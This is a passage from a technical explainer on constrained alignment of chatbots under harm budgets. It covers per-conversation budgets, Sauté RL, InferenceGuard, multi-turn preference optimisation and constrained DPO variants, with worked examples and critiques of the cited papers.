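In the fasting example, the budgets were 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The first three replies stayed within their budgets, but the fourth scored 0.3 and exceeded its budget by 0.2. The total exceeded the limit by the same amount.

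The developer doesn't have to add up the whole conversation again at each turn, because

z_1 = d and z_(t+1) = z_t − c_t

The equivalence holds for each conversation separately, so a policy keeps the total within d with probability one exactly when it follows the rule at every turn with probability one. (Neither a cap fixed in advance nor a limit on the average has this property.)

With a discount factor γ, the rule is still c_t ≤ z_t, but the budget changes by

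z_(t+1) = (z_t − c_t)/γ

The division makes unused budget grow. With γ = 0.8, the budgets in the fasting example are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.375, so the fourth reply fits within the budget. With γ = 0.9, a remaining budget of 0.1 grows to 0.29 over ten harmless turns. A patient user could then get a reply that the model would have had to withhold earlier.

In their survey, Wachi and colleagues state the discounted version as a lemma, but the printed formula has an index that is off by one. Its sum stops at the turn before the current one. In the fasting example (with γ = 1), the scores before turn 4 add up to 0.4, which is within the limit, yet the fourth reply breaks the rule, so the two sides of the printed formula disagree. The sum has to include the current turn:

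c_1 + γ · c_2 + … + γ^(t−1) · c_t ≤ d exactly when c_t ≤ z_t

The survey's proof uses the sum over all turns, so the slip doesn't affect its conclusion that a limit on every conversation's total is a special case of a varying cap on each turn.

### Why the best reply depends on the budget

The rule determines which replies the model may give, but not which of them is best. Suppose a conversation has at most two turns. In the first, the model can give a general answer (reward 1, harm 0) or a detailed one (reward 2, harm 0.3). Half of all users then ask a follow-up question, and the rest leave. The model can answer the follow-up fully (reward 4, harm 0.4) or decline (reward 0, harm 0). The table gives the expected reward for the whole conversation if the model follows the rule.

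| Budget at the start | General answer first | Detailed answer first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 4 |

With a budget of 0.5, the model should save it for the follow-up question. With 0.8, it has enough for both answers. With 0.35, it couldn't answer the follow-up question anyway, so it loses nothing by giving the detailed answer first. The user's first message is the same in all three rows, so a model that isn't given its budget can't make the right choice in all of them. A fixed λ doesn't help either, because the detailed answer is better whenever λ is below 3.3, whatever the budget.

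In general, let V(h_t, z_t) be the highest expected reward from turn t to the end of the conversation. Leaving out the KL penalty,

V(h_t, z_t) = max over replies with c_t ≤ z_t of { r_t + E[V(h_(t+1), z_t − c_t)] }

This is a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a situation in terms of the next choice and the value of the situation that follows. A harmful reply uses some of the budget, so the model loses whatever later reward it could have earned with that amount. In the example, the detailed answer reduces later reward by 2 points if the budget is 0.5, and doesn't reduce it if the budget is 0.35 or 0.8.

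### How Sauté RL works

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, built a training method on this idea. The name is short for "safety augmented", and the method was meant for robots and other machines. It changes the task and leaves the learning algorithm alone:

1. Add the remaining budget to the state, so that the policy chooses its action on the basis of both the situation and z_t.
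2. After each action, subtract its cost from the budget.
3. While the budget is zero or more, pay the usual reward. Once it is negative, replace the reward with a penalty −n.
4. Train on the changed task with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

The developer can also draw a different starting budget for each run. The policy then learns how to act under many budgets, so the developer can choose the limit after training.

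In step 3, Sootla and colleagues' formula bases the penalty at each time step on the budget before that time step, so the penalty arrives one time step after the breach. This delay makes no difference in their theory because the process never ends. But in the fasting example, the budget before the fourth reply is still 0.1, so if the conversation ends with that reply, the model never receives the penalty. The developer should therefore use the budget after the reply, z_(t+1), which is −0.2.

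Sootla and colleagues prove three results under mild assumptions about costs, actions and transitions. First, for any finite n, the Bellman equation holds, and the best policy needs only the current state and the remaining budget as input. Second, as n grows, the value of the best policy converges to its value under an infinite penalty. Third, if the problem with an infinite penalty has a best policy with a finite expected cost, that policy is also the best among policies that stay within the limit with probability one. It must stay within the limit because any positive probability of exceeding it would make the expected cost infinite.

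The last result does not cover policies trained in practice, because a computer cannot use an infinite penalty. According to the paper, the best policy for a large n may in some settings be a poor approximation to the safe policy. Training may also fail to find the best policy for the chosen n.

### What the experiments found

The first test was a simulated pendulum that had to swing upright while spending little time in a range of unsafe angles. Sootla and colleagues added the remaining budget to the state in three standard algorithms, and every test run stayed within the limit. Some runs of the Lagrangian versions of the same algorithms exceeded it. The researchers describe their policies as safe with probability one, but they tested each method on 500 runs, 100 for each of five trained policies. Zero breaches in 500 runs is compatible with a breach rate of up to about 0.6%.

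On a double pendulum, the methods that limited the mean cost learned to keep costs low from some starting positions and ignore them from others. The policies with the remaining budget in their state stayed within the limit from every starting position and also did best on the task.

In a harder test, a small robot had to reach a goal beside a hazard, with a budget of 20. These figures come from the training runs:

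| Method | Task score | Mean cost | 90th percentile of cost | 99th percentile of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.89 | 16.18 | 52.00 | 55.08 |
| Learned λ, limit on the mean | 2.96 | 19.21 | 52.00 | 55.05 |
| Limit on the worst cases (CVaR) | 2.90 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 33.02 |
| Budget in the state | 2.77 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The comparison with the learned λ doesn't show that either training method is better. The robot without any limit already had a mean cost below 20, so a limit on the mean required no change in behavior and no increase in λ. The table does show how much a limit on the mean can allow. The comparison with the CVaR limit is fairer because both methods target the worst runs, and the budget removed most of the bad runs that remained under the CVaR limit. At least 99% of the runs with the budget had no cost. The rest must have averaged at least 19 to produce the mean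 of 0.19, and in separate tests a few runs exceeded the limit.

In one experiment, policies trained with a single starting budget of 60 did about as well at budgets of 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, although a few runs exceeded the limit. In another, policies trained with starting budgets between 5 and 100 stayed within the limit more reliably. All the test budgets lay within that range, so the result doesn't show that a policy can handle budgets outside its training range.

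In the other experiment, the researchers removed one part of the method at a time. Without the penalty, the policy behaved as if there were no limit. With the penalty but without the budget in the state, the double-pendulum policy became too cautious, leaving much of its budget unused and doing clearly worse on the task. The single-pendulum policy hardly needed the budget in its state, because it always started from nearly the same position and had spent about the same amount by any given moment. Conversations vary far more, so a language model is more like the double pendulum in this respect.

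The size of the penalty, n, had surprisingly little effect. With a limit of 40 and n between 0 and 100,000, 95% of runs stayed at or below 39.7 at every setting. Even n = 0 discouraged breaches, probably because the policy earned no reward for the rest of the run after a breach. Raising n to 100 reduced breaches, but they became more common again when n was 10,000 or more. The paper attributes this to numerical problems, since the ordinary reward per step was between 0 and 1. The task score was highest at n = 1,000.

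### Raising the starting budget during training

Sauté RL aims for a safe policy at the end of training but does nothing to prevent breaches during training. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) address this in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*. They observed that policies with small starting budgets caused smaller bursts of cost early in training, so their method, Simmer, starts with a strict budget and raises it to the intended one.

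The simplest version sets the budget by a fixed schedule, for example 10, 15, 20 and 25. A second version uses a PI controller, which is the PID controller from the voucher experiment without the derivative term. It raises the budget when recent costs are below the scheduled value and lowers it when they are above. The third version learns by trial and error whether to raise, lower or keep the budget. It gets a reward of 2 for lowering the budget when costs were clearly too high or raising it when they were clearly low.

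On the pendulum, the controller and the learning version both caused fewer breaches during training than a fixed budget did, but neither prevented an initial burst of breaches. The controller did better than the learning version, but it had the advantage of a schedule that the researchers had written in advance. The researchers note that the method needs more training data because it in effect learns a series of safe policies.

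If a simulator plays the user, a chatbot's breaches in training do no harm because no person reads the replies. The schedule would be more useful to a developer who trains on conversations with real users. However, a model that starts fine-tuning with a budget near zero may learn to refuse nearly everything and then have to relearn how to help as the budget rises. Sootla and colleagues assume that the policy can do its task at every budget on the schedule, and a developer would have to check this for conversations.

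With default settings, a standard Lagrangian method had trouble converging on the pendulum, but with the remaining budget in its state, it almost never exceeded the limit on the mean. The authors did not tune the plain version for this test, so the gap may be smaller in practice. Their explanation is that the policy otherwise gets information about a breach only when the run is over, while the budget shows at every step how close it is. In the paper's example, a robot can take either of two safe paths through a hazard. The paths cross, and switching paths at the crossing would break the limit, so the robot's choice there has to depend on which path it took.

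### A budget for the tokens of one reply

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to language models. Each token is an action, and the state consists of the prompt, the tokens so far and the remaining budget, which starts at 10 for every reply. After each token, the system subtracts from the budget the harm that a cost model assigns to the text.

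Their system, InferenceGuard, leaves the language model's weights unchanged. It adds a small critic that reads the model's internal activations and the remaining budget. To train the critic, the researchers sampled five replies to each training prompt. The critic learned to predict whether a partial reply would end within its budget and how helpful it would be. When a user sends a prompt, the system works as follows:

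1. Sample several continuations, each a fixed number of tokens long.
2. Give a large penalty to those that have spent the budget or that the critic expects to spend it. Rank the others by expected helpfulness.
3. If none is acceptable, sample again, and block the tokens that the failed attempts used at each position.
4. Keep the best continuations and extend them until the reply is complete.

This works for tokens because the cost model can score an unfinished reply, and the system can discard a bad continuation before anyone reads it. The search cannot undo an earlier turn, because the user has already received that reply. Working at inference time (when the trained model answers users) avoids the expense of retraining the language model, but every reply takes more computation.

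On prompts from the Safe RLHF project, 91.04% of replies stayed within the budget with Alpaca-7B as the underlying model, and 100% did with the safety-trained Beaver-v3. Versions of other search methods that subtracted a fixed multiple of the harm did worse. They let some replies exceed the budget and made others needlessly cautious, because they penalized harm even in replies well within it.

Of Alpaca-7B's replies, 9% exceeded the budget, although the paper's theorem guarantees safety with probability one. The guarantee covers only the optimal policy under an infinite penalty. The search tries a limited number of samples, and after its last attempt it continues with what it has, even if that exceeds the budget. The 100% figure also calls for some caution, because the same cost model guided the search and scored the results. The proof also assumes that costs are never negative, but Safe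 RLHF's cost model can produce negative costs.

Ji and colleagues found that adding the budget to methods that choose one token at a time without looking ahead did not help. The budget had no influence on the choice until it ran out, and by then it was too late to recover. This matters for fine-tuning because a penalty for breaching the budget is useful only if it also applies to the earlier choices that led to the breach.

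The budget resets with each reply, so it does not limit the total harm of a conversation. Twenty replies could each have a harm score just under 10 and add up to almost 200.

### Fine-tuning on whole conversations

To limit the conversation's total, the budget has to carry over from turn to turn. The training loop is the one for the Lagrangian method, with these changes:

1. Draw a starting budget for each simulated conversation, for example between 0 and 1.
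2. Before each reply, give the model the remaining budget z_t as well as the history.
3. Instead of charging λ for each unit of harm, subtract a penalty n from the reward of a reply that makes the budget negative.

Training still scores each reply on the rewards of later turns as well as its own, so if a model uses up its budget at turn 2 and breaks the limit at turn 4, the reply at turn 2 is also penalized.

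We have little direct evidence of how well this would work. Sootla and colleagues trained simulated robots, and Ji and colleagues did not fine-tune the language model. Gao and colleagues trained on whole conversations, but they limited the mean and did not include a budget in the state. Someone else may have published a fine-tuning run that includes the remaining budget, but the design choices below rest on arithmetic and on experiments with simulated robots.

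### Where to show the budget

The most direct option is to put the remaining budget in the text that the model reads, for example by adding "0.1 of 0.5 remains" to the developer's instructions. The model can then adapt each reply to the exact amount. A developer can also use one trained model with different limits, such as a low one for a children's app and a higher one for a service for doctors. Liu and colleagues gave a model its risk level as an input, and their work suggests that language models can learn to respond to such a number. A developer who rounds the budget to a few levels should round down, so that a reply that fits the displayed budget also fits the real one.

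This option has two drawbacks. First, a harm scorer has to run after every reply for as long as the model is in use, because the remaining budget can't be calculated without it. Second, users may try to exploit the budget by writing a false figure into their messages, or by asking the model how much is left and planning their requests accordingly. Training conversations should include such attempts.

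Alternatively, the developer can give the budget only to the critic that estimates future rewards during training. The critic can then tell a safe situation from one close to the limit, which makes the training signal less noisy. The critic isn't needed after training, so the chatbot can run without a scorer. But the model then has to infer its remaining budget from the conversation. It can do this only roughly, and only if the starting budget is always the same, because otherwise identical conversations can have different amounts left.

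The simplest option is to use the remaining budget only to compute the reward, without giving it to the model or the critic as input. Sauté RL's double-pendulum policy became too cautious under these conditions. A language model might do better because it has the whole transcript, while the pendulum policy's state included no record of past costs.

### How large the penalty should be

Suppose a detailed answer earns 3 points more than a cautious one but has a probability p of breaking the limit, because the model can't predict exactly what it will write or how the scorer will rate it. With a penalty of 10, the detailed answer is worth 3 − 10p more than the cautious one, so a perfectly trained model would choose it whenever p is below 30%. To lower that threshold to 1%, the developer needs a penalty of 300.

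One can also bound the share of whole conversations that break the limit. Let R_max be the highest possible total reward, and let V_s be the reward, less the KL penalty, of some policy that never breaks the limit. The best policy must be worth at least as much as the safe one, so

R_max − n · P(breach) ≥ V_s, and therefore P(breach) ≤ (R_max − V_s)/n

If the highest reward is 7 and a model that always declines gets 2, a penalty of 500 keeps the breach rate of the best policy at or below 1%. The actual rate is usually lower, but the bound applies only to the best policy, which training may not find.

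No finite penalty brings the risk to exactly zero, because with a KL penalty the best policy gives some probability to every reply the reference model could write. For example, let β = 1 and n = 10, and suppose one reply is certain to break the limit but earns 3 points more than a cautious one. If the reference model writes both equally often, the best policy writes the harmful reply about once for every 1,100 times it writes the cautious one (a ratio of e^(−7)).

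With a very large penalty, the model may learn to avoid breaches but almost nothing about which harmless conversations are most helpful. Suppose standard GRPO compares eight conversations that start from the same message. Seven have rewards of 1 to 7, and the eighth breaks the limit and gets −1,000. After division by the standard deviation, a one-point difference between two of the harmless conversations shrinks to 0.003. With a penalty of 10, it would be 0.2. Sootla and colleagues saw a similar effect at very high values of n, although they used a different algorithm. A developer can leave out the division, or start with a moderate penalty and raise it until breaches in test conversations are rare enough.

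### What the model should do when the budget is spent

The conversation can continue after the budget reaches zero, because the model may still give any reply with a harm score of zero. For most requests, at least one such reply is helpful. If fasting advice has used up the budget, for example, the model can still help the user with a tax form or give them the number of an eating disorder helpline.

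The model may be unable to stay within its budget when every available reply would do some harm. In their work on safe exploration, Wachi and colleagues give the example of a cap of 0.1 when every action adds 0.5. A conversation can reach such a point if even refusals get small positive harm scores. If each refusal scores 0.03 and ten turns remain, the model must keep 0.3 in reserve to be able to refuse on every turn. The developer can enforce this by letting the model use only the budget above that reserve. A better solution is to fix the scorer so that appropriate refusals score zero.

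Wachi and colleagues' method, MASE, avoids dead ends by penalising the step that leads into one, before any breach occurs. At each step, it estimates the harm of every action, with a margin of error, and permits only actions that would stay within the cap even at the top of that margin. If no action qualifies, it makes an emergency stop and penalises the previous action. The penalty is larger when the estimates are more certain, so that the policy doesn't learn to avoid situations that looked dangerous only because of poor data. In tests on simple simulated tasks, the method broke no limits, even during training.

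A chatbot could use a similar check before it sends a reply. The system scores a draft, sends it if the score fits the remaining budget, and otherwise has the model write another. If 30% of drafts are over the budget and the drafts are independent, four in a row fail 0.8% of the time. After four failures, the system sends a fixed message that scores zero. As long as such a message exists, the measured total cannot exceed the limit, however the model was trained. Training with the budget is still worthwhile because a model that rarely fails the check gives better replies than one whose drafts are often replaced by the fixed message.

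When a refusal would do harm, such as after a message about an overdose, the fallback should give emergency contacts or transfer the user to a person. The developer has to arrange for someone to be available for these transfers.

The developer also has to decide what happens after a breach. Sauté RL gives the same penalty at every later step, whatever the policy does, so it would not discourage a chatbot from adding more harm once over the limit. It is better to let the training conversation continue and penalize every further unit of harm. Ending the conversation at the breach would leave the model untrained for such situations, which may arise in use, for instance if a better scorer later raises the score of an earlier reply. Some training conversations can also start with the budget at or below zero, so that the model learns to go on helping without adding harm.

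## Using preference data from whole conversations

To train with a learned λ or a remaining budget, a developer needs a score for every reply in every simulated conversation. For single prompts, DPO doesn't need scores because it trains directly on pairs of replies that annotators have compared. For dialogue, the developer first has to decide whether annotators should compare two replies to the same history or two whole conversations.

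### What annotators can compare

A comparison of two replies to the same history shows which reply is better, but annotators can't see what either reply would lead to. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* gives the example of a chatbot that lacks the information to answer a question well. An immediate answer looks more helpful than a request for details, although the request may lead to a better conversation. With harm, annotators often make the opposite mistake and rate a reply too favorably. For example, an offer to go into detail looks harmless, but it can lead to a harmful answer if the user accepts.

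A comparison of whole conversations includes these later effects and harm that builds up from fragments, but it doesn't show which turn made the difference. Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *SDPO* that if a conversation loses because of one bad reply, training also treats its good replies as bad. A conversation may also win only because the other party behaved differently.

A developer can have a simulator continue the conversation from each of two replies, then compare how the conversations end. This isolates the effect of one reply while still counting what follows. But the result depends on how the model behaves in later turns, which changes during training.

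### Multi-turn RLHF

The researchers behind *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, most of them at Google, tested all three kinds of feedback. They don't assume that a hidden reward explains the annotators' choices. Their goal is a policy whose conversations win at least half of all comparisons against any other policy, with a KL penalty for leaving the reference model. This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither of two competing players can gain by changing strategy. Their algorithm, multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), repeats four steps:

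1. The current policy produces two conversations from the same starting point.
2. A preference model, trained beforehand on compared conversations, estimates the probability that one beats the other.
3. A critic uses these estimates to learn Q(h, y), the chance that the conversation will win if the model gives reply y after history h, minus the KL penalties still to come.
4. The policy shifts towards replies with a high Q.

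With step size η, the new policy is proportional to

π_ref(y|h)^(βη) · π_old(y|h)^(1−βη) · exp(η · Q(h, y))

The researchers prove that the policy's KL distance from the equilibrium after t rounds is at most a constant divided by t + 1. The proof covers policies that can store a separate probability for every reply to every history, which a neural network can't do.

In the main experiment, a language model played a teacher explaining a topic to a simulated student. Some students wanted discussion and became anxious during lectures. Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, compared the conversations. The table shows how often it preferred each method to ordinary single-turn RLHF.

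| Method | Teacher with 770 million parameters | Teacher with 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF on whole conversations | 55% | 82% |
| MTPO (a variant that mixes in the reference model) | 72% | 93% or 95% |

(The paper's table has two entries for the last comparison, and they don't quite agree.)

Continuing the conversation to its end from each reply before comparing the two didn't help much. With the smaller teacher and a smaller judge, RLHF on whole conversations beat RLHF trained on labels made this way in 59% of comparisons, and RLHF trained on ordinary single-turn labels in 60%. The researchers attribute this to the labels describing the old policy and becoming biased as the policy changes.

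They also trained a simulated car dealer to sell at a high price. MTPO reached an average score of 58.6 using only comparisons, about the same as the 58.4 that a standard algorithm reached using the price itself. So comparisons of whole conversations can carry enough information to replace a reward, at least in a simple task. The same kind of model produced the preference data and judged the teachers, so the main result measures agreement with that model rather than with people. Neither task involved harm or a limit.

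### The best reply probabilities

When MTPO's update no longer changes the policy, the policy is proportional to π_ref(y|h) · exp(Q(h, y)/β). The best policy under the Lagrangian method has the same form, with a different Q.

To derive it, fix λ and start at the last turn. Only one reply remains, so the single-reply formula applies, and the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y|h) · exp((r − λ · c)/β). One turn earlier, a reply is worth its own reward minus its harm penalty, plus the expected value of the history that follows. Working back to the first turn gives

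Q(h_t, y_t) = r_t − λ · c_t + E[V(h_(t+1))]

π*(y_t|h_t) = π_ref(y_t|h_t) · exp(Q(h_t, y_t)/β) / Z(h_t)

V(h_t) = β · log Z(h_t)

Z(h_t) is the normalising term, which makes the probabilities of all replies add up to 1. V(h_t) is the best achievable value from the history h_t onward, after the penalties for harm and for moving away from the reference model. V is zero when the conversation is over.

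In this example, a conversation has at most two turns, β = 1 and λ = 2. At the first turn, the model can give a plain answer (reward 1), and the user leaves. Or it can also offer further details (reward 1.2), and every user accepts. Neither reply does harm. At the second turn, the model can decline (reward 0, harm 0) or give the details (reward 1, harm 2). At each turn, the reference model chooses each option half the time.

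The details are worth 1 − 2 × 2 = −3, so the best policy gives them only 5% of the time. Reaching the second turn is worth log(0.5 + 0.5 · e^(−3)), or −0.64. This is negative even though declining scores zero, because raising the rate of declining from the reference model's 50% to 95% incurs a KL penalty. The offer is therefore worth 1.2 − 0.64 = 0.56, less than the plain answer's 1, and the best policy makes it 39% of the time. A policy optimized for only the immediate reply would make it 55% of the time.

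### What cancels and what does not

DPO works because the normalising term drops out. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives

Q(h, y) = β · log(π*(y|h)/π_ref(y|h)) + V(h)

V(h) is the same for two replies to the same history, so the difference between their Q values depends only on the two log ratios. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this cancellation for single prompts. It also holds at any turn of a conversation, provided that the annotators' choices reflect Q, which includes the effects of the reply on the rest of the conversation. If annotators judge only the replies themselves, DPO learns the policy that makes the offer 55% of the time.

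For a whole conversation, substitute the definition of Q and add up the turns:

Σ_t (r_t − λ · c_t) = β · Σ_t log(π*(y_t|h_t)/π_ref(y_t|h_t)) + V(h_1) + Σ_(t≥2) (V(h_t) − E[V(h_t)])

Here E[V(h_t)] is the expected value of V(h_t) just before the user writes the message that completes h_t. If two conversations open with the same message, V(h_1) cancels, but the last sum usually doesn't. It measures how much better or worse the user's messages turned out than expected, which is rarely the same in two conversations. If users were perfectly predictable, this sum would be zero, and DPO on whole conversations would be exact.

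Suppose only half of users in the example accept the offer. The expected value after the offer is then −0.32, but the actual value is −0.64 if the user accepts and 0 if the user leaves. Two conversations with the same first reply can therefore differ by 0.64 before the model has written anything else. A loss that leaves out the last sum attributes this difference to the replies.

### Direct multi-turn preference optimisation

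*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) gets around the normalising term by changing the KL penalty. Its method, DMPO, compares the two models' occupancy measures instead of their reply probabilities at each history. An occupancy measure gives the frequency of every pair of history and reply, with later turns discounted. It is a single distribution over all such pairs, so it needs only one normalising constant, and every turn of every conversation adds that same constant to the sum.

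The constants cancel when the two conversations have equal length. For unequal lengths, Shi and colleagues divide each discounted sum by the sum of its weights, which gives the constant a total weight of 1 in both conversations, so it still cancels. The probabilities of the user's messages also cancel, as they do in the ordinary KL penalty. The result is a DPO loss that gives less weight to the log ratios of later replies. For four turns and a discount factor of 0.9, the weights are 1, 0.71, 0.45 and 0.21.

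This is awkward for limiting harm, because in many harmful conversations the harm comes near the end, where the weights are lowest. Dividing by the length also turns the total into an average. Without discounting, a 5-turn conversation and a 20-turn conversation would count as equally harmful if every reply scored 0.1, although their totals are 0.5 and 2.

Shi and colleagues call their loss an approximation because the best occupancy measure may be impossible to reach. A model chooses its replies but not the user's messages, so it can't make every history occur as often as the formula requires. They tested DMPO with 7-billion-parameter models on simulated shopping, household and science tasks, none of which concerned safety. On the shopping task, DMPO scored 0.701, compared with 0.698 for a method that applies the ordinary DPO loss to whole interactions. On familiar kinds of science task,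 DMPO scored 0.724 and the other method 0.685.

Ma and colleagues object that DMPO applies the discount twice, because the occupancy measure already includes it, and that DMPO divides by length without a proof to justify it. Their alternative compares segments of equal length. A language model finds the turn where a conversation went wrong, and the policy produces five new continuations from that point. The language model then picks the segment that made the best continuation better than the original, and training compares it with a segment of the same length from the original.

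On SOTOPIA, a test of simulated social situations such as negotiations, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on these segments scored 8.56 out of 10 for reaching its goal when talking to a copy of itself. Training with DMPO gave 8.28, and training with DPO on single turns gave 7.95. When the losing segment had two more turns than the winning one, training collapsed and the model could no longer hold a conversation. Two extra turns in the winning segment did less damage, but scores were still lower than with segments of equal length.

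The experiments support using segments of equal length better than the published derivation does. The occupancy measure at each turn includes the probabilities of all earlier replies, so adding up three turns should give the replies weights of 3, 2 and 1, but the printed loss weights them equally. Equal lengths also don't remove the effect of chance differences in the user's messages, although starting both segments from the same history reduces it.

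### Adding a limit on mean harm

At least three methods extend DPO with a limit on mean harm. All three deal with single replies, so x is again a prompt and y a reply.

Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, start with a trained reward model r and a trained cost model c. For a given λ, they compute r − λ · c for both replies in each pair and draw a new winner using Bradley-Terry probabilities. They run DPO on the relabelled pairs, measure the mean cost of the resulting model's replies, adjust λ and repeat. A reply that won on helpfulness can lose once harm is penalised. For example, replies with rewards of 3 and 2 and costs of 4 and 0 have adjusted values of 3 and 2 at λ = 0, but 1 and 2 at λ = 0.5.

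They compared models on 2,000 test prompts, with a limit of 0 on the mean cost:

| Model | Mean reward | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO on helpfulness | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| First model from Safe RLHF | 0.39 | −11.64 |

With λ = 0.4, the model just meets the limit and keeps much of the gain in helpfulness. But the costs vary widely between replies. If they were normally distributed with the spread Liu and colleagues report, nearly half the replies would still have a cost above zero. The comparison with Safe RLHF is also uneven because that model had a different starting point.

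Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Policy Optimization, or SACPO, needs neither a reward model nor a cost model. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, train first for helpfulness and then for safety. Let π_1 be the best policy for helpfulness alone. Their theorem, restated for a harm score, is that the best policy within the limit is proportional to

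π_1(y|x) · exp(−λ · c(x, y)/β)

This follows from the single-reply formula, because exp((r − λ · c)/β) is the product of exp(r/β) and exp(−λ · c/β), and the first factor is already in π_1. A developer can therefore train in two steps:

1. Run DPO on pairs ranked by helpfulness, with the usual reference model and KL weight β.
2. Run DPO on pairs ranked by safety, with π_1 as the reference model and β/λ as the KL weight.

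For a safer reply y_s and a less safe reply y_u, the loss in step 2 is

−log σ( (β/λ) · [ log(π(y_s|x)/π_1(y_s|x)) − log(π(y_u|x)/π_1(y_u|x)) ] )

The two steps can use different prompts and, by the theorem, can be done in either order. SACPO needs the right λ but doesn't learn it. Wachi and colleagues tried a range of values because they consider measurements of a language model's safety too noisy for updating λ during training. They also tested a shortcut, which was to train with a λ that is deliberately too high and then average that model's weights with the helpful model's, in proportions chosen by experiment.

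They started from Alpaca-7B, the model used for Safe RLHF, and had GPT-4 judge helpfulness on 129 harmless prompts and safety on 83 provocative ones. Several of their models beat those from Safe RLHF on both measures. The order of the steps usually made little difference. But contrary to the theorem, it made a noticeable difference when the second step had a very weak KL penalty (β/λ = 0.01), possibly because training did not find the best policy in each step.

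Wachi and colleagues also bound how far SACPO can exceed the limit. The bound grows exponentially with the combined error in the learned reward, harm and λ, divided by β. With β = 0.1, a combined error of 0.5 contributes a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. The bound shows that the excess vanishes as the estimates become perfect, but it is too loose to certify that a real model stays close to the limit.

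*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* adds a way to learn λ. It also trains a helpful model π_1 with DPO, and uses the log ratio between π_1 and the reference model in place of a reward model. Its loss for pairs ranked by harm looks more complicated than SACPO's:

−log σ( (1/λ) · [ D(y_u) − D(y_s) ] ), where D(y) = β · log(π_1(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

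However, π_ref cancels within D, leaving β · log(π_1(y|x)/π(y|x)). Substituting this gives the loss in SACPO's second step. The two methods therefore train the same policy when λ and the data are the same, and any difference in results must come from the choice of λ or from training details.

To update λ, the algorithm samples replies from the current model and asks annotators several times whether each reply is unsafe. It converts the share of "unsafe" answers into a cost with the inverse of the logistic function, so a share of 73% gives a cost of 1. It then updates λ in the usual way, with a limit of zero on the mean cost. For a policy picked at random from all K rounds, the shortfall in reward and the excess over the limit are both guaranteed to be of order 1/√K, plus errors from limited data.

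Repeated human labelling was too expensive, so Du, Kong and Srikant, who developed the method, either used fixed values of λ from 1 to 4 or started from the model with λ = 2 and adjusted λ with an existing cost model. On Safe RLHF's test prompts, the models trained with fixed values of 2 and above matched SACPO's weight-averaging shortcut but did worse than the final Safe RLHF model. The adjusted version did better than the shortcut after less than an hour of extra training. The scores came from Safe RLHF's reward and cost models, which may be biased towards models trained with related reward and cost models.

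Constrained DPO and primal-dual DPO include a procedure for meeting a limit, but SACPO meets one only if the developer finds a suitable λ. In all three methods, the limit applies to the mean harm of single replies.

### Whether two steps are enough for a conversation

The proof of SACPO's theorem multiplies two exponentials for a single reply. In a conversation, the exponent is Q, which includes everything that follows, so it isn't obvious that helpfulness and harm still separate. A short calculation, not in the SACPO paper, shows that they do if each step solves the problem for the whole conversation.

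Let π_1 be the policy that maximises the total reward minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), and let V_1 be its value function. The formula for the best policy, without the harm penalty, gives

β · log(π_1(y_t|h_t)/π_ref(y_t|h_t)) = r_t + E[V_1(h_(t+1))] − V_1(h_t)

The log ratio isn't equal to the reward, because it also contains the change in V_1. Now add up the turns and average over the conversations that some policy π produces. The later V_1 terms cancel in pairs, leaving only the one for the opening message:

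E[β · Σ_t log(π_1(y_t|h_t)/π_ref(y_t|h_t))] = E[r_1 + … + r_T] − E[V_1(h_1)]

The second step maximises −λ · E[C] − β · KL(π ‖ π_1). Using the line above to replace π_1 with π_ref turns this into

E[r_1 + … + r_T] − λ · E[C] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − E[V_1(h_1)]

The last term depends only on how users open their conversations, and the rest is the original problem with both reward and harm. The two problems therefore have the same best policy. Randomness in the user's messages doesn't distort the result here because the second step averages over all conversations, whereas DPO puts each pair of conversations into a logistic function before averaging.

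In the two-turn example, the first step accounts for the reward for details, so π_1 makes the offer 69% of the time. The second step accounts for the later harm and lowers the rate to 39%, which matches training for both at once.

The result does not hold if annotators label one turn at a time. With immediate labels in both steps, the final policy is proportional to π_ref(y|h) · exp((r_t − λ · c_t)/β), which does not depend on later turns. The model makes the offer 55% of the time after the first step, and the second step does not change this because the offer itself is harmless. The mean total harm is 0.052 instead of 0.037.

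Getting only the second step right doesn't help. If annotators judge immediate helpfulness but the second step counts all later harm, the model makes the offer only 26% of the time, because it has learned about the harm that follows an offer but not the reward. In a longer conversation, such a model could avoid useful lines of discussion just because they continue for several turns.

The calculation also assumes that the users are the same in both steps and that λ is correct. The correct λ depends on the final policy's mean total, which can't be measured from stored pairs alone. The developer therefore has to generate new conversations after the second step and, if the mean total misses the limit, repeat that step with a new λ. DPO loses much of its simplicity when the limit applies to whole conversations.

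Even then, the method limits only the mean harm across conversations. To aim for a limit in every conversation, a developer could include the remaining harm budget in the conversation history and take it into account when labelling preference pairs. With 0.3 left, a very helpful reply with a harm score of 0.2 could be preferred to a harmless one, but with 0.1 left, the harmless reply would be preferred. DPO would make replies that exceed the budget less likely but wouldn't rule them out, so the system would still need to check replies before sending them.

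### Training against harmful conversations

Researchers who train models to resist harmful conversations usually reward safe behaviour and measure how much harm remains, without setting a limit on it. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared several such methods on the same training conversations.

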